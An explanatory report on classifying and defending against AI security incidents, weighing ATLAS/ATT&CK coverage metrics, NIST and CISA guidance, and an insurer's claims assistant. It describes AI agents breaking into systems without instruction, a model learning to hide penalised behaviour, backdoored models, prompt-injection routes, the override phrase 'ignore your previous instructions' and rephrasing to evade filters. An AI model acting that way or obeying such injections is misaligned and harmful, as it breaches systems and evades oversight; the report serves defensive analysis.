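Most of these measures would also help against an outside attacker. The insurer should limit its assistant's access whether it fears a hostile letter or the assistant's own bad judgement. The practices draw on NIST's existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

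A few measures make sense mainly because the agent itself is the source of the incident. The agencies advise operators to investigate and pause similar agents, since copies of one model may behave the same way. They recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them, presumably because a related model might share the fault. They also call for "training-safe recovery" after an incident during training. If developers simply penalised the behaviour they noticed, the model might learn to hide it, so recovery must avoid both reinforcing the behaviour and making it harder to detect.

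The practices are recommendations, not test results, so they don't show how well any of this works. Even so, National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If that happens, the boundary between "instructed" and "uninstructed" could affect who pays for an incident.

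### One scheme or two

One reason to include control incidents in an attack taxonomy is that victims may not be able to tell them from other intrusions. Hugging Face saw an intrusion that nobody publicly connected with OpenAI for several days. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents had breached a government system. Until then, Australian investigators could have named the techniques but could hardly have known whether to call the event a control incident. TechRadar's author considers the agencies' exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot for companies in this position.

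Existing technique names also describe much of what an agent does. ATLAS has an entry for escaping from a container. Its "discovery" tactic covers efforts to learn about a system, which is close to what METR believed the agents were trying to do. With a shared vocabulary, a defender could compare an agent's break-in with a criminal's and see whether the same measure would stop both.

US agencies have grouped these risks together. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a call for evidence that closed in March 2026, listed hostile data, poisoned models and harmful actions taken without any hostile input as security risks of agents. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, guidance from CISA, the NSA and agencies in four other countries put "behavioral misalignment" alongside familiar concerns such as excessive privileges.

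The argument for a separate scheme for incidents in which an agent acted on its own is that the remedy depends on the cause. A team that blames an attacker will look for the way in and close it. If the agent acted on its own, it may find another route, so the developers have to examine how they trained and supervised it. Counting both kinds of incident together would also distort the statistics. ATLAS labels a technique "realized" only if a "threat actor" has used it, and it is unclear whether an agent in a test qualifies. If it does, a rise in realized techniques might reflect careless testing rather than more crime.

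NIST seems to be leaning towards separation, since it may split its revised incident guidance into two parts. The reason, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, is that a technically secure system can still cause harm. Even two schemes may be too few. SC Media warns against merging the Hugging Face break-in with the tests that could reach the internet by mistake, because an unknown software flaw caused the break-in, while a configuration error gave the tests internet access.

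Much of the disagreement would disappear if incident records kept the method separate from the cause. A record could have one field for the technique, using ATLAS or ATT&CK where it fits, and another for who directed the action: the operator, an adversary, nobody, or not yet known. Nelson already describes AI's role as varying by incident, since AI can be a victim or can deceive people on someone's behalf. Hugging Face could have recorded the techniques on the first day and left the second field open until OpenAI identified its agents.

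Separate fields would not help with an invented policy clause, which involves no attack technique. Analysts could also still disagree about what an operator had implicitly forbidden. Participants in NIST's May workshop discussed the need for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Agreeing on terms would help, but someone would still need to give the same incident reports to several analysts and publish how often their labels matched.

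## Does covering the listed techniques lead to better mitigation?

Nobody appears to have published evidence that organisations suffer less harm from attacks on AI as they cover more of a taxonomy. The available research, mostly on conventional computer networks, suggests that a coverage figure helps a company find techniques it has ignored, but reveals little about how well its defences would work against the techniques it has covered.

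Several things have to go right before an entry in ATLAS protects the insurer. For a model file that hides hostile code, five links connect the list to less harm:

1. *Listing.* The taxonomy includes the technique.
2. *Mapping.* Somebody decides which measures address it, such as scanning model files before anyone opens them.
3. *Installation.* The insurer sets up a scanner and runs it on every download.
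4. *Effectiveness.* The scanner catches hostile code in the forms attackers use, which include Pickle files, Keras's Lambda layers and programs hidden in archives.
5. *Less harm.* The insurer loses less data or money than it would have lost without the scanner.

Mitigation coverage reaches the third link at most, because a technique counts as covered once it has one relevant measure. Some companies report coverage after reaching only the second link, when the measure exists only in a spreadsheet. A scanner that recognises only Pickle files would count the same as one that recognises all three forms.

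### From a listed technique to an installed measure

The evidence is strongest for the taxonomies' coverage of attacks, since the main ones are long and have few confirmed gaps. It is weaker for their mapping of techniques to mitigations. MITRE's OpenClaw table lists no mitigation for three of its techniques, and Cisco's first release only partly mapped techniques to controls. More mappings exist for conventional attacks. For example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has mapped ATT&CK techniques to the CIS Safeguards, a common set of security controls.

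Even a complete mapping contains a lot of opinion, as *Your ATs to Ts* (2025) acknowledges. Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025) show how much in *Closing the Chain*. They studied 106 published reports on the SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils attacks, which together described 114 ATT&CK techniques. They then looked for measures against those techniques among the 73 in P-SSCRM, which combines the recommendations of ten earlier frameworks and which Haque and colleagues later used to study labelling errors.

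Hamer and colleagues matched techniques to measures in four ways. They followed existing links from one framework to the next, asked a language model about each possible pair, worked through ATT&CK's own mitigations, and collected the advice in the reports. Together these methods produced 4,366 different pairs, but only 235 of them, about 5%, came up in at least three methods.

Some of the other pairs are correct, because some methods could be applied to only part of the list. But a company that relied on a single method could mark many techniques as covered based on pairs that the other methods did not support. For instance, the researchers judged the language model to be wrong about 18% of a sample of 150 pairs.

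A company can install a detection rule for a technique and still have little reason to trust it. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports on research into 14,652 threat detections, which are rules that raise an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. The research found that 47% of them needed fixing and that one in three relevant ATT&CK techniques had coverage gaps.

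Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026) describes a commercial service that gives customers a coverage scorecard for ATLAS as well as ATT&CK. UltraViolet Cyber says that in one customer trial it identified a way to raise ATT&CK coverage from 59 of 222 techniques (27%) to 136 (61%). Its engineers test each new detection against data before switching it on, which is better than counting labels. But the increase is the seller's own figure for one customer, and it counts techniques that have a detection, so it does not measure how many ways of performing each technique the customer could detect.

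### Two ways out of eight

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense proposed a measure of the fourth link in September 2026. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) starts from the usual way of reporting coverage, an ATT&CK chart with covered techniques marked in green. A cell is often green because somebody has labelled a detection rule with the technique's name, so two companies can both show green and differ greatly in what they would detect.

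Feffer's remedy is to count *implementations*, which are behaviourally distinct ways of carrying out a technique. For example, one ATT&CK technique is creating a scheduled task, a program that Windows starts automatically at a set time. An intruder can create the task through PowerShell, the command-line program schtasks.exe, an XML definition file, or a direct edit to the Registry, where Windows keeps its settings. The result is the same, but a defender could detect different activity in each case. A rule that looks only for schtasks.exe will miss a change made directly in the Registry.

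An implementation is broader than a procedure. Two intruders who run the same command with different file names follow two procedures but use one implementation. Counting implementations is manageable because nobody has to list every possible file name.

In Feffer's illustration, a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two. Its implementation coverage is 2/8, although the cell on the chart is green. This does not mean that the company would catch a quarter of attacks. That depends on what attackers do:

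chance of detection = (u₁ × d₁) + (u₂ × d₂) + … + (u₈ × d₈)

Here *u* is the share of attacks that use a given implementation, and *d* is the chance that the company's rules detect it. If attackers use the two watched implementations 90% of the time and the rules always detect them, the company catches 90% of attacks, but it catches none if the attackers notice and switch to the other six.

The value of *d* depends on what Feffer calls detection quality, which has two parts. One is *robustness*, or how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or alter the signal a rule detects. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid* gives the example of a rule that recognises a malicious program by its hash, which an attacker can defeat by changing one byte and rebuilding the program. A rule is more robust if it detects something the technique requires.

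*Precision* is how well the signal separates malicious activity from normal activity. A signal that is strong on one of the two qualities can be weak on the other. Creating a scheduled task always leaves some trace, which an attacker may be unable to avoid, but administrators also create tasks for good reasons, and an alert for each one would soon overwhelm the staff. A hash rarely causes a false alarm, but it is easy to evade.

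The Center has built a calculator that scores a company's rules for all three properties. It uses a catalogue of implementations, which a language model helped compile from ATT&CK's examples and Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small attack tests. The calculator matches each rule to the catalogue and to the log fields the rule needs, then looks up standard scores for robustness and precision.

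A score of 8/8 counts only known implementations, so an unknown ninth would not lower it. The standard values don't account for how noisy a signal is at a particular company, where an old backup program might create scheduled tasks all night. Because the calculator works from the text of the rules, the company has to check separately that its computers are sending the logs.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 rules for Windows security logs, written in the common Sigma format. It found that the rules' ATT&CK labels alone did not show the depth or quality of detection.

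The second case study considered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that has gained lasting access to American critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The group is a demanding test because it "lives off the land", using tools already on its victims' computers, so its commands can look much like an administrator's. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense found that Windows rules can cover a high share of techniques but still miss some implementations of them, and can lack robustness and precision.

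Both studies support the claim that a mapped rule is not necessarily an effective one. Neither shows that companies with higher implementation coverage suffer fewer break-ins, and both come from the organisation that devised the measure.

A rule also does no good if nobody responds to its alert. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes tests by CISA's red team at two critical infrastructure organisations. At the first, the team broke into several workstations, gained higher privileges across the network and moved to other systems without the security staff flagging any of it. At the second, the staff caught and isolated the first attempt, so the testers continued from an assumed break-in, and the staff intercepted some of that activity too. CISA stressed good processes and communication, which a chart of techniques doesn't cover. Two organisations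 are too few to show which difference between them mattered most.

### How much of this applies to AI?

These studies concern conventional attacks, and their lessons apply almost unchanged when such attacks target AI systems. The malicious LiteLLM code was ordinary malware, so companies needed good detection rules for their servers to catch it, whatever AI model they were running.

Prompt injection is much harder to divide into implementations. Windows offers a limited number of ways to create a scheduled task, so analysts can hope to list most of them, but an attacker can word a hidden instruction in endless ways, in any language or encoding. The insurer could instead count the routes by which an instruction might arrive, such as letters, emails, web pages, tool descriptions and the assistant's memory. This would help if it revealed that nobody was checking the memory. But knowing that four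 of the five routes were covered would not tell the insurer how many instructions get through each one.

The same injection also works on some attempts and fails on others, so the insurer can't simply mark a route as blocked. Recent research finds that determined attackers who adapt to a prompt injection defence can usually get past it, even when the defence stops nearly all standard attacks.

Robustness carries over better. An attacker can evade a filter that looks for the words "ignore your previous instructions" by rephrasing, just as they can evade a rule that looks for a file's hash by changing the file. A limit on whom the assistant may email is much harder to avoid, because the attacker would need another way to get the data out.

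Precision may be the hardest of the three to achieve for agents. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls a technique "ambiguous" when its visible traces do not reveal whether the intention was malicious. Much of what an agent does is ambiguous in this way. The claims assistant opens medical reports and sends emails all day, and a theft would consist of the same two actions. The Center advises using context to resolve the ambiguity in conventional networks. The insurer could do the same by checking whether the email's recipient is involved in the claim and what the assistant read just before writing the email.

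The approach hardly fits poisoning. A model with a backdoor runs no suspicious command and may leave nothing unusual in any log to score. The Center's distinction between a label and a working defence therefore applies to AI, but its calculator does not provide scores for AI attacks, because its catalogue covers ATT&CK techniques and its log mappings cover Windows.

### Five out of five, twice

A technique count can leave out a lot of information, as an invented example shows. Suppose the insurer and an engineering firm both use AI agents and have chosen the same five techniques from ATLAS, each with five known implementations. Both organizations have at least one detection for every technique, so both report coverage of five out of five.

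| Technique | Implementations the insurer detects | Implementations the firm detects | Attempts against the insurer | Attempts against the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80 | 5 |
| Unsafe AI artifacts (hostile model files) | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 | 80 |
| AI agent context poisoning | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AI agent tool credential harvesting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 | 5 |
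| Data destruction via agent tools | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 18 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 100 | 100 |

The insurer's assistant reads letters from strangers, so most attackers try prompt injection. The engineering firm's agents read only internal documents, but its staff download many models, so most attackers send hostile files. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that attackers use each implementation equally often and that a detection never fails.

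The insurer catches 16 of the 80 injection attempts and 17 of the other 20, or 33 out of 100. The engineering firm catches 64 of the 80 hostile files and 6 of the rest, or 70 out of 100. Ranking the two by implementation coverage alone would put the insurer first, since it detects 72% of the implementations and the firm only 40%. If the two companies swapped attackers, the insurer would catch 93 attempts and the firm 25.

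In this example, the insurer should next pay for detecting another implementation of prompt injection, because that would catch 16 more attempts, while detecting the last implementation of context poisoning would catch only one more. Either would raise implementation coverage by four percentage points and leave the score at five out of five.

In practice, the insurer would know the attackers' preferences only roughly, from its own logs and reports about similar companies. If it blocked most injections, some attackers would switch to hostile files, so it could not safely drop the detections that now catch only a few attempts. The calculation also treats all attempts as equally harmful, though a single deletion of the claims database might do more harm than all the injections combined.

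### What a list is good for

A blank cell is more informative than a green one. If the insurer's assistant has a memory and the insurer has no measure against changes to it, that is a real weakness, and the team can see it without an implementation count. Without the list, a team with a strong background in networks might never have thought to ask about the memory.

A list that records how attacks connect can also help a team find one measure that works against several of them. An attacker could get a medical report out of the insurer by hiding instructions in a letter, poisoning the assistant's memory or publishing a tool with a misleading description. If all three routes end with an email to a stranger, the limit on recipients blocks them all, including versions the team has never seen.

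Hamer and colleagues used this idea to rank measures. They scored each one by multiplying the number of techniques it addresses by the number of attacks (out of three) in which it would have helped. Multi-factor authentication, for example, addresses two techniques and would have helped in two attacks, so it scores four. In the table of the ten highest scores, the number of techniques can be calculated from the published score.

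| Measure | Attacks | Techniques | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| System monitoring | 3 | 29 | 87 |
| Boundary protection, such as firewalls | 3 | 25 | 75 |
| Monitoring changes to settings | 3 | 11 | 33 |
| Scanning tools for each environment | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Updating dependencies | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Security design review | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Controlling the flow of information | 3 | 5 | 15 |
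| Protecting stored information | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Fixing vulnerabilities in order of risk | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Role-based access control means giving each person or program only the permissions its job requires. Most of the ten are ordinary security measures, although the attacks are well known as software supply chain attacks. Hamer and colleagues suggest that supply chain risks are similar to ordinary security risks and that organisations need the basics first. This fits the evidence on AI agents, where excessive permissions allow many different tricks to cause serious damage.

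The same study found that complete coverage of a framework can still leave gaps. Three useful measures were missing from all ten of the frameworks behind P-SSCRM:

- *Support for open-source software*, for instance by paying the people who maintain it. The XZ Utils attackers gained control by pressuring a maintainer to share his role.
- *Scanning tools* that look for malware and unexpected changes in the places where developers build, test and run software.
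- *Response partnerships*, through which organisations share information and help one another during an attack.

The missing scanning tools rank fifth in the table, yet a company could adopt everything in all ten frameworks and still lack them. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework contains none of the top five measures, although another NIST framework includes role-based access control.

Like most coverage metrics, the ranking records whether a measure addresses a technique, but not how well. A measure that slightly hinders thirty techniques scores far higher than one that reliably stops two, which may be why multi-factor authentication ranks so low. The SolarWinds attack also heavily influences the ranking because it involved 94 of the 114 techniques. Hamer and colleagues leave effectiveness to future research, so their list is a sensible place to start but does not show how much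 harm each measure would prevent.

### What a coverage target does to a budget

Coverage causes more problems when a company makes it a target. A coverage percentage gives every technique the same weight, even though techniques differ greatly in importance. Security Boulevard's *What does MITRE ATT&CK coverage really mean* (2026) points out that techniques aimed at containers don't matter to a company that doesn't run Kubernetes, a system for managing them, while phishing appears near the top of threat reports year after year. A company can leave irrelevant techniques out of the calculation, but then it can also raise its score by deciding that a difficult technique is irrelevant.

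A manager who has promised to raise coverage from 60% to 80% by December has a reason to choose the cells that are easiest to fill. At the insurer, the manager might add ten simple rules for attacks nobody has tried and leave the filter on incoming letters as it is, because the cell for letters is already green and improving the filter would not raise coverage. Staff would then have to maintain the ten new rules and investigate their false alarms. Nobody can write a workable detection rule for many ATT&CK techniques, so a target of 100% would encourage people to add useless rules just to fill cells.

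Vague names for mitigations make it easier to mark a technique as covered when the defense is weak. MITRE's OpenClaw table recommends "guardrails" for six of its 14 techniques. The word could mean a list of forbidden phrases, a second model that judges the first one's answers, or a program that blocks certain actions. These differ greatly in strength, but a company could mark all six techniques as covered by using any of them.

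The table doesn't rate how well "Guardrails" resist attacks. To provide such a rating, a supplier would have to state which attacks it tried, how many times, whether the attackers could adapt, how many attempts succeeded and how many legitimate requests the guardrail blocked. Even then, the rating would apply only to the model and tools tested.

A coverage table can list a measure for a step that attackers still get past. In EchoLeak, a table for Copilot would have listed measures at three steps, and the researchers bypassed all of them.

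The list is still worth keeping, since a company without one can neglect the letters just as easily. It is better used to find blank areas than to decide spending, which should depend on which attacks are likely, what they would cost, and how well current measures perform in tests. On those grounds, a measure that covers few cells may deserve most of the money.

### Acting at an earlier stage

The last link, from effective measures to less harm, is the hardest to test. A company that improves its detection may record more incidents because it misses fewer of them. Large companies tend to have more security measures and more attackers, so a comparison between companies could make the measures look useless or even harmful.

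Two cases offer some evidence that covering the listed techniques helps. Pinned package versions protected people who used LiteLLM's ready-made image. In the XZ Utils attack, some Linux distributions, including Debian, released updates in stages, and Hamer and colleagues say this reduced the number of affected systems. Both measures limited the spread of an attack without anyone having to recognise the malware, but neither case shows that a higher coverage score was responsible.

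Both measures also worked early, before hostile code reached the systems at risk. Encouraging people to think about earlier stages is probably the most useful thing a lifecycle view adds to a plain list of attacks. A team that sees only the finished claims assistant will naturally think about filtering its answers. For some threats that is too late:

| Decision | Later alternative | Why acting earlier may help | Support |
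|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a model file before anyone opens it | Filter the model's answers | Hostile code runs when the file loads, before there are any answers | Known behaviour of the file format |
| Examine a model's origin and test it before adoption | Filter the model's answers | An answer caused by a backdoor may look normal | Mostly reasoning |
| Test the compressed version of a model | Test only the original | Compression can change a model's behaviour | Research on models, but no comparison of harm |
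| Delay and stage package updates | Look for malware after installation | Others may discover the malware first | Individual attacks, such as XZ Utils |
| Secure access to a supplier's logs in the contract | Ask for them after an incident | The supplier may have deleted them | Reasoning and practitioners' experience |

The case for checking a model before adoption is strongest when the threat is hostile code. If the code steals a password while the model is loading, no output filter can undo the theft. Before adoption, the insurer can also reject a suspicious file with little disruption, because nothing depends on the model yet.

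Checking a model before adoption can help against backdoors, but not reliably. Suppose a tampered model approves every claim from one clinic. A filter on its answers would have little to flag, because each approval would be polite and plausible, and this is a reason to check earlier. However, tests before adoption can also miss a backdoor, and records of the model's origin help only if the publisher is honest and its own data was clean. A monthly check of payments by clinic might find the problem sooner than either.

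To test the wider argument for acting early, researchers could give similar companies the same budget, have some spend it on checks before adoption and others on filters, and compare their losses. Nobody seems to have done this. Until someone does, the insurer has good reason to check models early but little basis for moving money from its later defences to those checks.

Acting earlier can also create risks. A company that waits two weeks before installing updates is safer from hijacked packages but stays exposed to flaws that the updates would have fixed. For example, OpenClaw users who delayed the January 2026 patch remained vulnerable to the one-click takeover. A company might sensibly delay routine updates and install urgent security fixes after a quick check, though an attacker could then try to disguise malware as an urgent fix.
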